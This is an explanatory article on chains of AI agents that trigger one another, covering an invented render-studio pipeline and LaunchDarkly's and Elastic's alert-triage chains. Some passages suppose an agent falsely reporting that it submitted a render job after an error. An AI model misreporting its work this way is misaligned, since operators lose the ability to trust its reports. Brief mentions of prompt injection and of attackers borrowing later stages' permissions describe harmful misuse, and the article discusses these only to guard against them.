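# Chains of AI agents in which one agent's output triggers the next

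## What it means for one agent to trigger another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to act on other systems towards a goal someone gave it. Most people encounter agents through a chat window, where nothing happens until they type a request. An agent can also start work when something changes in a service, such as when a message arrives, a payment fails, or a colleague edits a file. Since an agent's own output is often a message or a file, it can trigger another agent. Agents linked this way form a chain, which can turn a line in a chat channel into a finished product without anyone looking at the steps in between.

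Cursor, which sells a code editor built around language models, runs agents of this kind on its own software. *Build agents that run automatically*, by Ma and two colleagues at Cursor (2026), describes several. One agent starts every morning, looks for recently merged code that lacks tests, writes the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the codebase. Another agent starts on every new pull request. It rates the risk of the change, approves low-risk changes itself, and assigns up to two reviewers to the rest. If the second agent does start on every new pull request, the two form a chain, although Ma presents them as separate conveniences. The first agent triggers the second by opening a pull request, and the second may then approve the first agent's code.

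That pair is enough to illustrate the vocabulary:

- Event: a recorded change in a service, here the appearance of a new pull request.
- Trigger: the rule that fixes which event starts a stage, here "start on every new pull request".
- Watcher: the part of a stage that looks out for events, here the software that picks up news of the pull request. It may ask the service again and again (polling) or wait for a notification (push).
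- Stage: one agent or program in a chain, with its input, its action and its output. The reviewing agent takes in a pull request, rates it, and puts out an approval or a list of reviewers.
- Handoff: the passing of a result from one stage to the next, directly or through a shared place. Here the pull request sits in a shared code repository, where the reviewing agent finds it.
- Chain: two or more agents arranged so that what one produces sets off the next, here the test writer and the reviewer.
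- Operator: the person or organisation that sets up a chain and keeps it running, here Cursor.

Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. If code written in advance fixes the path, the guide calls the system a workflow. A chain usually combines the two. An operator writes the triggers in advance and they don't change, while the model decides what happens within each stage.

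Triggers can be very simple. Cognizant's *Continuous and Trigger-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes one that starts an agent only if a message contains the word "alert". The message "temperature alert in zone 4" starts it, and presumably "no alert today" would too. One agent can have several triggers, and in Cursor's product any one of them is enough to start a run. In more complex cases, a language model decides whether to trigger the next step. AWS's *Observer and monitoring agents* describes agents that read logs, performance figures and user actions, and judge whether what they find deserves an alert. AWS calls these agents passive because they do not act directly, yet the outputs it lists for them include automatic repairs and the start of further agents.

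### A central program, or stages that react to events

An operator can connect stages by putting one program in charge of them, which software engineers call orchestration. *Pipeline Integration Patterns*, documentation from the data-streaming software company Redpanda, gives an example in which a pipeline sends each customer comment to an agent that translates it, then to one that judges its sentiment, then to one that routes it to the right team. A single configuration file lists the three calls in order.

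Anyone who opens that file can see which stages exist and in what order they run. For this reason, n8n, which makes a tool for building automations, recommends central coordination for work that needs a strict audit. It also warns that every stage then depends on the coordinator.

The file does not make clear whether the answers are any good. In Redpanda's longer example, the pipeline sends every transaction to an agent that returns a fraud score from 0 to 100. It puts transactions that score 80 or above in one queue, those that score from 50 to 79 in another, and everything else in a queue named "transactions-cleared". If the agent's reply is not in the expected format, the pipeline replaces the analysis with an empty record. That record has no score, so the transaction would presumably go into the cleared queue. This is only a teaching example, but a reader can follow every line of it and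 miss this problem.

The other way to coordinate stages is without a central program. Each stage watches for events of a certain kind, does its work and publishes an event of its own. Engineers call this style choreography. Three Dots' *Choreography* illustrates it with a ticket shop. The orders service publishes an event when a customer places an order. The payments service responds by charging the customer and publishing a payment event, which triggers the shipping service to schedule delivery. No single component holds the whole sequence. Windley (2011), in *"Data Incoming!" Event-Based Systems and Self-Determination*, explains that the sender determines the outcome of a request, whereas the receiver determines the outcome of an event, and the event's sender may never learn that anything happened.

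This lets an operator add a stage without changing the existing ones, since the new stage only has to subscribe to their events. It also makes the whole chain hard to see. *Event Collaboration* (Fowler, 2006) gives the classic explanation. Suppose event A leads to B, and B leads to C. The person who works on A thinks about B, and the person who works on B thinks about C, but nobody considers both links, so nobody notices that A now leads to C.

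Fowler gives the example of a hospital with two systems that each follow a sensible rule. One releases an operating room whenever an operation is postponed, because rooms are scarce. The other postpones an operation whenever a pre-operative test shows a problem, at least until a clinician has reviewed the result. A patient arrives, having fasted and prepared, and a test shows a problem. The second system postpones the operation and the first releases the room, as their designers intended. Minutes later, a clinician reads the test and decides to go ahead, but the room has already gone to another operation.

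Fowler adds that the program code doesn't help much in finding such a sequence either, because the links between components exist only in configuration data, possibly in several places. Camunda (2023) also warns that chains of events are typically not visible, which makes faults harder to track down. Camunda has an interest in making this point because it sells software for central coordination, but Fowler made it seventeen years earlier, and he sees much to recommend in the event-driven style.

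Fowler also notes that a component that must request data from another stops when the connection fails, while one that keeps its own copy continues working. The second component may then act on outdated information, so stopping is sometimes better.

Events are easy to record and useful in an investigation, and Fowler's *Focusing on Events* recommends keeping them as an audit trail. The operator can link these otherwise separate records across stages, along with the inputs, actions and permissions at each stage, to form a trace that lets someone follow a single run from beginning to end.

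### Three things that look like a chain

A single agent can take dozens of steps, each building on the one before, and Anthropic's guide warns of compounding errors in such runs. But the agent is pursuing one task and can check a doubtful result against its original instruction. The next stage in a chain may have only what the previous stage handed over. If the test writer misread the purpose of a function, the reviewing agent receives tidy tests for the wrong purpose, and nothing in them reveals the mistake.

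Several agents can also work on the same question, either voting or giving answers and criticising each other's. Anthropic's guide describes a voting arrangement in which several prompts check the same piece of code for security holes. The answers are collected together, so the operator can see where they disagree and look more closely. In a chain, by contrast, each stage does a different job. The sentiment agent in Redpanda's pipeline never produces its own translation, so it cannot disagree with the translator's, and an operator who wants a second opinion on the translation has to add one.

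A fixed automation rule, such as "if an email has an attachment, save the attachment to this folder", involves no model. It does the same thing every time, and its author can list in advance everything it might do. Such rules can still trigger one another, as the hospital's did, so cascades could surprise people before language models existed. A language model, by contrast, accepts free text, its output varies from run to run, and it can take many different actions, including ones the operator did not foresee. It may also wrongly treat a sentence in the material it reads as an instruction, a weakness that security researchers call prompt injection.

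### From scheduled jobs to agents that start on events

Programs that start without a person at the keyboard go back decades. The Unix utility cron, which dates from the 1970s, runs a command at set times, and system administrators still use it for backups and reports. By the mid-2000s, event-driven business software was familiar enough that Fowler catalogued its patterns. In the early 2010s, services such as IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") and Zapier let people connect online services without knowing how to program.

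Developers began adding language models to these older systems quite recently. In January 2025, Chase proposed the name "ambient agents" for agents that respond to a stream of events instead of waiting for a chat message (*Introducing ambient agents*, 2025). Chase's company, LangChain, makes tools for building agents, and his example was an assistant that handled his own email. He did not want it to run unattended because, he wrote, an agent that runs fully on its own in the background "really can't make a mistake". Instead, the agent was to notify him of things it could not do itself, ask when it lacked information, and submit risky actions such as outgoing mail for approval.

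Commercial products soon offered agents that run unattended as well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. In six of them, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, deployed agents could start in response to an event, such as a new email or a database change, and carry out the task with no human involvement. The index covers prominent general-purpose products and leaves out tools that only write code, so it doesn't show how common the practice is overall.

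Cursor's release followed in March 2026, and a similar one from Anthropic in April. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), developers who wanted its coding agent to run by itself had managed the cron jobs and servers themselves. Now they could save a prompt once and have it run on a schedule, on a call from another program, or on an event in a code repository. In one suggested use, whenever a change is added to a Python library, an agent ports it to a sister library in Go and opens a pull request there. In another, an agent reviews each new pull request. An operator could set up a chain in an afternoon, perhaps without thinking of it as one, by adopting both for the Go library, where the first agent's pull requests would trigger the second agent.

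### Reliability and accountability

Errors can accumulate in a chain when nobody reviews each step. If each of five stages gets its part right 95 times in 100, and errors are independent and never repaired, the whole chain gets about 77 runs in 100 right. Real chains will depart from this figure in both directions, since a later stage may catch an earlier mistake, or the stages may share a blind spot. Shared blind spots are plausible because nearly all the products Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three families of models.

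The arithmetic also assumes that somebody can tell a good run from a bad one. According to Anthropic's documentation for its scheduled agents, the status "Succeeded" describes how a session ended, not whether the agent completed the work. A run can receive this status even if the network blocked the agent's requests or a tool was missing. This is a silent failure, in which a stage reports success while its result is wrong or absent. A stage may also never start, because the same service caps repository events per hour and drops those above the cap until the hourly window resets.

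Operators can use two kinds of defence, gates and checkpoints. A gate is an automatic check at a handoff that can stop or correct a result before the next stage uses it. A checkpoint makes the chain wait for a person's decision. Both have drawbacks, and it is unclear where in a chain they help most or whether people at a checkpoint actually examine the results.

It is harder to determine who is accountable for what a chain does. When one of Anthropic's scheduled agents submits code or posts a message, it does so through its user's linked accounts, so the action appears as the user's own even if the user was asleep at the time. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent deployed in a business as the joint product of the platform, which cannot anticipate every use, and the customer, who cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. They were describing a single agent. In a chain, the mistake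 and the damage may occur in stages run by different operators, each of whom can point out that their own stage worked as designed.

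## A chat message that starts a render job

This section follows one invented example from start to finish. The studio and its customers are fictional, but the tools and services are real and behave here as their makers document them.

A small studio makes short product films for furniture shops. A producer types into the studio's Discord chat, "Oak table film again please, with the new logo." The message triggers agent A, which finds the film's three-dimensional scene, swaps the logo and submits a render job. A program then computes every picture, or frame, of the film from the scene, which is the slow part. The film runs for 20 seconds at 24 frames a second, so the job has 480 frames, and it takes about 38 minutes. Agent B watches the job, checks the frames, joins them into a film and saves it in a published folder. Agent C watches that folder and emails the customer a link. The chain has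 four stages, including the render program, and the producer does nothing after the first message.

| Handoff | Event | What it carries | Trigger | Permission used |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Producer to agent A | New chat message | Text, sender's ID, message ID, time | Any message from a sender on A's list | Read the chat and reply in it |
| Agent A to render program | New job in the queue | Job number, scene file, frames 1 to 480, output folder | A free machine takes the oldest job | Edit scene files, submit jobs |
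| Render program to agent B | New line in the job's log | Job number, frame number or final status | The line "complete" | Read the log and frames, write to the published folder |
| Agent B to agent C | New file in the published folder | File name, job number | Any new film file | Read the customer list, send email as the studio |

Only agent A sees the producer's message. Agent B receives a job number and a set of pictures, so it cannot tell whether they show the logo the producer wanted. An operator can prevent this by attaching the message and its ID to the job and passing both along at each handoff. The ID also makes it easier to trace a failed run.

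The producer may have no right to email customers in the studio's name, but one sentence in the chat leads to such an email. Anyone who can start agent A can in effect use agent C's permissions, and attackers have exploited chains in this way. If agent C also announced each film in the producer's chat, its announcements could trigger agent A again and create a loop.

### Polling and push

Agent B could poll the render queue every 30 seconds to find out when the render has finished. Over 38 minutes it would poll 76 times and detect the finish 15 seconds late on average. This adds little load. *Ditto Factory* (tedahn, 2026) describes a system that turns chat messages into coding jobs for agents and polls for each job's result every five seconds. Ten jobs at once produce two requests a second, which tedahn considers negligible.

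More seriously, polling can miss changes because it only shows the state at each check. If the render crashes and the queue restarts it within the half-minute between checks, agent B sees "running" both times. But polling also makes it easy for agent B to recover from its own failures. If it is down for ten minutes, its next check still returns the current state.

With push, the service contacts the receiver when something happens. Slack's *The Events API* describes this as "Slack calls you". The service usually does this through a webhook, a web request sent to an address the receiver has registered. The receiver gets the message almost at once, without repeatedly checking for it, but it must be running and respond in time. Many common faults in a chain start when the receiver is down or responds too late.

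### Waking agent A through a channel

Suppose agent A runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally waits for its user to type into a terminal. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* describes channels, which are small programs on the same machine that pass outside events into an open session. In November 2026 channels were still a research preview, with ready-made plugins for Telegram, Discord and iMessage.

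Anthropic explains that the Discord plugin polls Discord for new messages and then pushes each one into the session. A webhook channel does not need to poll, because it listens on a local port and outside systems send events to it.

Events arrive only while the session is open. If somebody closes agent A's session on Friday evening, a message sent on Saturday triggers nothing. To keep a session always on, Anthropic suggests running Claude Code in a background process or a terminal that stays open. Anthropic's routines, the scheduled and event-driven agents from the previous section, avoid this problem because they run in its cloud (Anthropic, 2026). But a routine starts a fresh session, whereas a channel delivers the event to a session that already has the project's files open and a record of the earlier work.

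The channel also checks who is writing. The producer messaged the bot, received a code and had somebody approve it in the session, which added the producer's ID to a list of permitted senders. The plugin silently drops messages from everyone else. Anthropic tells developers who build channels to check the sender rather than the chat room, because otherwise anyone in a permitted group chat could send text to the model. The check is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but a new producer who asks for a film before being approved gets neither a film nor a refusal, which makes the fault hard to recognise.

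Claude Code may need a person's approval before agent A submits the job, and the session then pauses until someone answers. A channel can forward the approval request to a phone, and Claude Code applies whichever answer comes first, from the phone or the terminal. Anyone who can reply through such a channel can also approve the agent's actions, so the list of senders is more important than it looks. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference* as of September 2026, an automatic classifier decides most of these requests on several paid plans, so the pauses should be rarer than they once were.

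An operator can also avoid the pause by using a setting that Anthropic (2026) added on 6 November, which denies any action that would otherwise wait for approval and lets the agent continue. This prevents a stall but may cause a silent failure. A producer who gets no reply from a hung session will probably investigate, but an agent that continues after a denial might tell the producer that the film is on its way even though it never submitted the job.

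Claude Code does not acknowledge the events it receives. When a plugin passes on a message, its call returns once the plugin has written the message to the connection, even if the model never reads it. If the session has not loaded the plugin as a channel, or if company policy blocks it, Claude Code drops the event without returning an error. Anthropic advises plugin developers who need confirmation to keep their own record of events and give the agent a tool for reporting back.

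### Watching the render line by line

Agent B can use a third method, streamed output. The render program prints a line for every frame, and the agent can follow these lines with Claude Code's Monitor tool. The agent writes a small script, the tool runs it in the background, and each line the script prints enters the conversation as a new message. Anthropic introduced the tool in April 2026 so that an agent would not have to keep its turn open with a loop that sleeps and checks again.

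The script should print only every sixtieth frame, any error and the final status, because a full log would give agent B 480 messages, nearly all of them useless. If agent B only needs to know that the job has ended, a single notification is enough. For this, pkg.go.dev's *monitor* (2026), the documentation of a similar tool written in Go, recommends a background command that waits for the condition and then exits.

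In September 2026, Anthropic still documented an option that let a watch run past its deadline. By late October, it limited every watch to five minutes by default and 30 minutes at most. The studio's render takes 38 minutes, so even the longest watch ends before the job does. Agent B then receives one notice and has to start a new watch, which would happen seven times per film with the default limit.

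Each restart leaves a short gap. If the render program prints "complete" during the gap and the new script reads only new lines, agent B will wait for a line it has already missed. The new script should read the job's current status before following the log. An operator who built agent B around the September option would presumably have to revise it, even though nothing in the studio's own chain would have changed.

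If the render service can push events, Monitor can instead open a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the server can send messages at any time. Each text message becomes one event. A message larger than one mebibyte (about a million bytes) ends the watch, which could happen if the service attaches large preview pictures to its updates.

### Events that go missing

A pushed event can be lost if the receiver is unavailable. Most services retry for a while. Slash's *webhook overview* specifies up to 12 retries with growing pauses between them. Photon, another webhook service, stops after six attempts, logs the event and drops it, and keeps no queue for the receiver to fetch it from later. The nominal pauses between attempts are 0.2, 1, 5, 10 and 10 seconds, or about 26 seconds in total. If the studio's folder service worked this way and agent C's server refused connections for half a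 minute during a restart, agent C could miss a film permanently. An outage of that length is realistic. Nylas' *Retry and debug failed webhooks* gives a software update that returns errors for 30 seconds as one example of how a receiver loses events.

In that case, the film is in the folder, but the customer receives no message. Agent C's records contain no error because agent C never started.

The remedy is to store the fact somewhere durable and use the event only as a prompt to check it. A developer writing on nikiforovall.blog built a message system for Claude Code sessions this way. Each message is a row in a database. A small watcher polls the database and prints a line when a new row appears. That line wakes an idle session, which then collects the message itself. The watcher never marks messages as read, so if a line goes missing, the message stays in the database and is only delayed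 until the session's next turn. Agent C could do the same by checking the folder every hour, and whenever it wakes, and listing any films for which it has no record of an email.

An event sent to a language model can also have no effect. In early versions of the same message system, agents received only a notice that mail had arrived, and they ignored it. They began to act when the notice included the message's number, kind and subject, a preview of the text, and a pointer to the inbox. The developer also had to make clear that the message was data from another agent and not a command from the user.

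### Events that arrive twice

The retries that protect against lost events create duplicates. Suppose the studio moves from Discord to Slack and connects agent A through Slack's interface. Slack expects an app to acknowledge each event within three seconds and may otherwise send it again. Agent A needs perhaps a minute to read the request and find the scene. If its program acknowledges the message only after agent A has finished, Slack may already have sent more copies, and each copy can start a 38-minute render. The customer would receive two emails about the same film.

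The program should therefore acknowledge the event at once and do the work afterwards. *Slack Events*, from the agent-building framework Agno, describes this arrangement and adds the shortcut of skipping any event that Slack has marked as a retry. This shortcut can lose events, because not every retry is a duplicate. If the program was down when Slack first tried to reach it, the retry is the first copy to arrive, and the program discards it.

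A safer remedy is to make the stage idempotent, meaning that handling the same event twice has the same effect as handling it once. Each event needs an idempotency key, a value shared by every copy of that event. Slash tells receivers to use the event's ID. When agent A's program receives a message, it first tries to write the key into a table that rejects duplicates. If the write succeeds, the program starts agent A. Otherwise, it acknowledges the event and does nothing more.

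The operator must decide what counts as the same event. If the key is the message ID, two copies of one message start only one render, and a new message asking for another version starts a second. The studio could never render the oak table film again if the key were the film's name. tedahn computes the key from the name of the chat service and the ID of the conversation, so all messages in a thread belong to one task. A random number would not work, because every copy of a message would get a different one.

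Two copies can also arrive at the same moment. If the program checks for the key and writes it later, both checks may find nothing and both copies may start a job. A database lock prevents this because only one process can hold it at a time. The table that rejects repeated entries also prevents it, since only one of two simultaneous attempts to write a key can succeed.

Besides a lock, the program needs a record of the keys that outlasts the job. In tedahn's system, a second message for a thread joins a queue while the first job runs. When the job ends, the system works through the queue, in some cases by starting a follow-up job. That is right for a new message, but if the second message is a copy of the first, the follow-up job could repeat the work. If a copy arrives after the job has ended, the lock would apparently no longer block it.

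Even then, if agent C records the key and crashes before it sends the email, the customer never gets the email. If agent C sends the email first and crashes before it records the key, the customer gets the email twice. Agent C can prevent both mistakes only if the email service accepts the same key and removes duplicates itself. Otherwise the operator has to decide which is worse. For a link to a film, a second email is probably better than none, while for an invoice or a payment the operator may prefer to stop and ask a person.

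### Events that arrive out of order

Slash warns that events created close together may arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the render fails at frame 212, the queue restarts it, and the second attempt succeeds. If the failure notice arrives after the completion notice, agent B may discard a good film and order another.

If the queue numbers its events, agent B can ignore any event with a lower number than the last one it handled for that job. If not, agent B can look up the job's current state in the queue whenever an event arrives and act on that. Claude Code's channels pass on events in the order they receive them, so events that reach a channel out of order stay out of order. Anthropic explains that when events arrive while the agent is busy, the channel delivers them together. This gives the agent a chance to notice that "failed" and "complete" concern the same job.

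The chain also needs a rule for old events. In another project on nikiforovall.blog, a user drags cards on a task board and an agent treats each move as an instruction. The newest move for a task overrides earlier ones. When an agent begins to follow the board, the system discards all earlier moves, because the developer thought it worse to carry out an outdated instruction than to miss one. Agent C should instead handle the films that piled up while it was down, since the customers are still waiting for them.

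### A crash that prints nothing

Suppose the render program runs out of memory at frame 212, about 17 minutes into the job, and the operating system kills it before it can print an error. If agent B's script waits for the word "complete", the script prints nothing, just as it would while a render is running normally.

A timeout limits how long this can last. tedahn stops every job after 30 minutes and posts a notice in the conversation where the job was requested. The limit has to be longer than a healthy job takes. In the studio, a 30-minute limit would stop every healthy render at about frame 380. If renders take more than an hour on busy days, the operator might allow 90 minutes, and agent B would then learn of the crash 73 minutes after it happened.

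Regular progress output lets the script detect a stalled render sooner. The render program normally finishes a frame in under five seconds, so three minutes without output means that something is wrong, and the script can raise the alarm at minute 20 instead of minute 90. The output must come from the render itself, such as its frame counter, because a separate timer that prints "still running" once a minute may keep printing while the render hangs. The timeout is still necessary, for example for a job that keeps restarting and so keeps printing low frame numbers.

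Agent B can also check the system that runs the jobs. While tedahn's monitor waits for a result, it uses that system to check whether the job is still running, and if the job has crashed, it reports the reason to the person who requested it. It does not retry after a crash, because a job that ran out of memory will probably run out again, but it retries once if a job ends normally with an empty result.

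The watcher can also crash. tedahn keeps the list of active jobs in a database so that a restarted controller can resume watching them. Without such a list, a restarted agent B would have no record of the job.

### A "complete" job with black frames

In the worst of these faults, every stage reports success. Agent A accidentally deletes the only lamp in the scene while swapping the logo. The render program then correctly computes 480 pictures of a dark room, so it prints "complete". Agent B reads the status and publishes the film, agent C emails the link, and the customer sees 20 seconds of black.

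A timeout or sign-of-life check would not catch this failure, because the job kept running and finished on time. Agent B has to check the output instead of the status, which it can do by counting the files and measuring the average brightness of each frame. Many films fade in from black, so the check has to allow some dark frames. Rejecting only films with more than 24 dark frames, or one second, would allow for the fade and still catch the missing lamp.

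A brightness check finds only the fault its author had in mind. If agent A had used last year's logo, the frames would still be bright and the check would pass them. To catch that mistake, agent B would need the producer's message and a way to compare it with the picture, perhaps a model that can read images. Such a model would also make mistakes, but it could detect faults that nobody had listed in advance.

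Other silent failures begin with a false claim by the agent. Agent A might write "I have submitted the render" after the queue has returned an error. tianpan.co's *Silent Success* (2026) recommends recording the agent's claim and the tool's result separately, and raising an alarm when they differ. It also recommends that tools return fixed fields, such as a status, the ID of any item created and an error code, because a program cannot reliably check a sentence. These measures would catch agent A's false claim but not the black film, because the render program returned "complete" and agent B truthfully repeated it.

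At the end of the chain, when the email server accepts agent C's message, that is also only a status. The address may be wrong, or the link may lead to a page that the customer does not have permission to open. Agent C could test the link from outside the studio's network and watch for returned mail.

### Four stages at 97 per cent

Suppose each of the four stages does its job correctly in 97 of 100 runs, and that failures are independent, so that a failure in one stage makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chain succeeds only if all four stages succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

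0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

Out of 1,000 requests, 970 get past agent A, about 941 past the render program, 913 past agent B and 885 past agent C, so about 115 fail somewhere. Each stage fails on 3 per cent of the requests that reach it, but customers see more than 11 per cent of their requests fail. For the whole chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 99.75 per cent of the time.

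If a stage reports its failure, the operator can have it try again. If the second attempt is independent of the first, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of cases, and the chain fails about 4 times in 1,000. But a program can retry a stage only when it detects the failure. The table shows the expected number of failed runs in 1,000, before and after each stage gets one retry.

| Share of failures that a stage reports | Without retries | With one retry per stage |
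| :- | :- | :- |
| All | 115 reported | 4 reported |
| Half | 57 reported, 57 silent | 1 reported, 60 silent |
| None | 115 silent | 115 silent |

The middle row is the most misleading. Retries nearly halve the total number of failures, but the failures the operator hears about fall from 57 to 1, so the chain looks almost perfect while about 60 customers in 1,000 still get a wrong film or none. Silent failures even rise slightly, because more runs reach the later stages and because a retry can itself fail silently. A check of the product, such as the brightness test, stops the bad film and turns a silent failure into a visible one that the chain can retry.

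The retry must also have a chance of succeeding. If agent B renders the dark room again, it will get the same result, because the fault is in the scene that agent A prepared. Agent B has to send the job back to agent A and say what is wrong. Retries can also create duplicates. If agent B's upload succeeds but the confirmation is lost, agent B will upload the film again, and agent C will need an idempotency key to avoid sending a second email.

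Assuming that the stages fail independently can make the estimate too pessimistic. Suppose the only failures come from the studio's storage, which stops all four stages in the same 30 runs out of 1,000. Each stage still succeeds 97 per cent of the time, but the chain fails 30 times instead of 115. If no two stages ever fail in the same run, the chain fails 120 times. So if 97 per cent is right for every stage, the true number must be between 30 and 120, and the independent estimate is close to the worst case.

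But 97 per cent may not be the right figure, because an operator usually tests each stage separately, with clean input. In the chain, agent B receives scenes that agent A has altered, and it may do worse on them. If its success rate falls to 90 per cent and the other three stages stay at 97, the chain fails about 179 times in 1,000. Finding out how far an error spreads from one agent to the next requires measurement.

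Failures that coincide do the most damage when one stage is supposed to check another. Suppose agent A misreads the request in 30 of 1,000 runs, and agent B, which now sees the producer's message, catches nine out of ten wrong films in tests. The operator would expect three wrong films to reach customers. But if both agents use the same model and both take "the new logo" to mean last spring's, agent B will approve the films that agent A got wrong, and all 30 could reach customers.

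## Two working chains that begin with an alert

Companies that run online services use monitoring software that raises an alert when something looks wrong, such as a jump in errors or a login from an unusual address. Many alerts are harmless, but someone has to investigate each one to find out. This work suits a chain of agents because it is repetitive and each alert can trigger the first agent.

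LaunchDarkly and Elastic have each published an account of a chain of agents they run on their own alerts. Both companies sell related products. LaunchDarkly's account ends with a waitlist for its agent tools, and Elastic's chain runs on the security software it sells. No outside party appears to have checked either company's figures.

### LaunchDarkly's three agents

LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor*, written by the engineer Ari Salem in September 2026, describes how his team used to handle alerts about failing services and failed software releases. Someone would read the alert, search the logs, decide whether the problem was real, and fix it or pass it on. Three Cursor agents now do most of this, and they communicate through tickets in Jira, a tool for tracking work.

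When an alert arrives, the triage agent examines the logs and the state of the release and posts a summary in the alert's thread. If it has at least medium confidence that the incident is real and needs action, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket. The validator agent then rechecks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and pass the matter to a person. Approval moves the ticket to the "Ready For Development" column. The implementation agent then makes the change, opens a pull request, and asks the on-call engineer to review it.

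In an earlier version, the agents handed work over through emoji reactions in Slack, which proved fragile and impossible to audit. A ticket has a status that people can inspect, and a stage can retry from it. Salem reports that getting work from one agent to the next delayed the team, while the reasoning inside each agent rarely did. The team also had to build connections and logins for the agents' tools, because an agent running in the cloud could do nothing without them.

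Duplicates were harder to handle here than in the film studio because two alerts with different IDs may describe the same fault, so the team had to define what makes two failures the same. The definition also depends on the state of earlier tickets. "Won't Fix" means the work was declined, and the team was tempted to also use it for tickets an agent had given up on. According to Salem, this would have silently broken the duplicate check, presumably because the chain would have ignored new alerts about a fault nobody had solved. Such tickets now go to a "Waiting" column with a comment explaining what to check, and the on-call engineer gets a notification.

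The chain still cannot resolve some alerts. Alerts about failed browser tests contain little detail, and the agents cannot yet reach the screenshots and records that would explain the failures, so these investigations end with "insufficient evidence". The chain also stalls when a plan requires changes outside a fixed list of code repositories. Stopping is reasonable in both cases, because the agents would otherwise have to guess.

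LaunchDarkly had earlier built a similar chain in which an agent produces the first event. An agent that has trouble with one of the company's tools can file a complaint, which triggers an automation that works out which tool is at fault and writes a plan. The system then notifies the team in Slack and creates a ticket.

### Elastic's fixed workflow with agents inside it

Elastic describes its chain in *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* (2026). A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for attacks on a company. A fixed workflow receives every alert and first tries to close it without a language model. For alerts that come from an internet address, it runs up to 16 database queries to check whether the address belongs to known company equipment. If any query returns a match, the workflow closes the alert and adds a tag giving the reason.

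For the remaining alerts, the workflow searches more than 20 data sources for background, such as the user's job, recent logins, and other alerts from the past 72 hours, and puts the results in a note. The Initial Triage agent reads the note and must begin its answer with a verdict, an assessment and a confidence level. If the verdict is "False Positive" and the confidence is "high", the workflow closes the alert; otherwise it continues the investigation. An unreadable answer should therefore keep the investigation going, whereas in Redpanda's fraud example it could send a transaction to the cleared queue.

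The workflow then opens a case file and starts whichever of 11 specialised agents suit the alert. An alert from a Mac, for instance, starts an agent that has two minutes to trace which program launched which. These agents may report only facts, because Elastic does not want one agent's interpretation to bias the final decision. A Final Review agent reads the whole file and writes a verdict with recommended actions. It can consult Elastic's published articles on attack methods but cannot query more data about the incident. If this agent rates the alert as false with high confidence, the workflow closes the case. Otherwise, an analyst opens the case, which already contains the agents' findings.

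Elastic chose a fixed workflow to coordinate the agents because the team handles tens of thousands of alerts a month. A workflow is fast, follows the same rules every time, and uses no tokens, the units of text that language model providers usually charge for. An agent that coordinated the others would have to call the model for each decision, and each call would include the whole conversation so far. The Initial Triage agent uses about 50,000 tokens per alert, while a general-purpose agent can use 500,000 or more, by Elastic's estimate. For 5,000 alerts, the difference is about 2.25 billion tokens.

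Elastic claims that investigations which took 30 minutes by hand now take less than three. The 30 minutes is how long an experienced analyst typically spends gathering context on a complex alert. For alerts that the Initial Triage agent closes, Elastic estimates 15 minutes or more in the same post. It does not say how many alerts it timed. The three minutes do not include the time the analyst needs to read the finished report and decide. The saving may still be large, but it is only useful if the investigation reaches the right conclusion.

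### What can end with nobody looking

| | LaunchDarkly | Elastic |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Where a person decides | The on-call engineer reviews each code change and handles waiting tickets | An analyst handles each case the chain leaves open |
| What can end with nobody looking | An alert that the triage agent dismisses, or a ticket that an agent closes | An alert or case closed by a query, the Initial Triage agent or the Final Review agent |
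| What remains afterwards | A summary in the alert's thread, or a comment on the ticket | A tag with the reason and a note on the alert |

In LaunchDarkly's chain, a mistaken repair has to get past the validator and then a person, but a mistaken dismissal does not. If the triage agent decides that a real fault is harmless, it opens no ticket, and the validator never sees the alert. An engineer may still read the summary in the thread, and some alerts page the on-call engineer separately. But Salem would like to move triage earlier, so that an agent decides whether to page anyone, and a mistaken dismissal would then prevent the page too.

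Three stages of Elastic's chain can close an alert. Elastic argues that these layers reduce the chance of closing a real attack, and the requirement of high confidence probably does help. But each stage receives only the alerts that earlier stages left open, so it can wrongly close more real attacks but cannot reopen those already closed. If each stage wrongly closes 2 per cent of the real attacks that reach it, the chain closes nearly 6 per cent of them (1 − 0.98³). The extra stages save analysts' time, but the chain misses more attacks than the queries alone would.

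The same applies to the queries, since one match out of as many as 16 is enough. The one Elastic published looks for a low-risk login in the past 24 hours from the same internet address as the alert, but it does not check whether the login belongs to the user named in the alert. An intruder who controlled an employee's laptop would appear under the employee's usual address, so the employee's own legitimate login might close the alert, and a fixed check can repeat that mistake every time. Elastic's engineers choose which checks apply to each detection rule, and they may have excluded the alerts where this would be most dangerous.

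If either chain wrongly dismisses an alert, someone could discover the mistake by reading the records. Elastic keeps a searchable reason for every automatic closure, and analysts can review any of them. However, its account does not describe a regular review, and an analyst with a shorter queue has little reason to search closed alerts. Analysts might discover the mistake only when the attacker triggers another alert or causes visible damage.

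Spot checks could easily miss real attacks that the chain had wrongly closed. Elastic gives the example of a team with 10,000 alerts a month whose Initial Triage agent closes 5,000. If five of those were real attacks, a random sample of 100 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, analysts would have to reread about 2,250 closed alerts. A better test is to stage harmless imitation attacks and see whether the chain closes the alerts they cause, because the operator then knows the right answer in advance.

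Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, which presents the version sold to customers, is more cautious than the account of its own team. Automatic closing is off until the customer enables it. Elastic advises customers to start with notes and tags, compare them with analysts' decisions, then allow automatic closing one rule at a time. It also tells them to watch missed attacks more closely than the length of the queue, which is good advice, although missed attacks are much harder to count.

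### Elastic's 92 per cent

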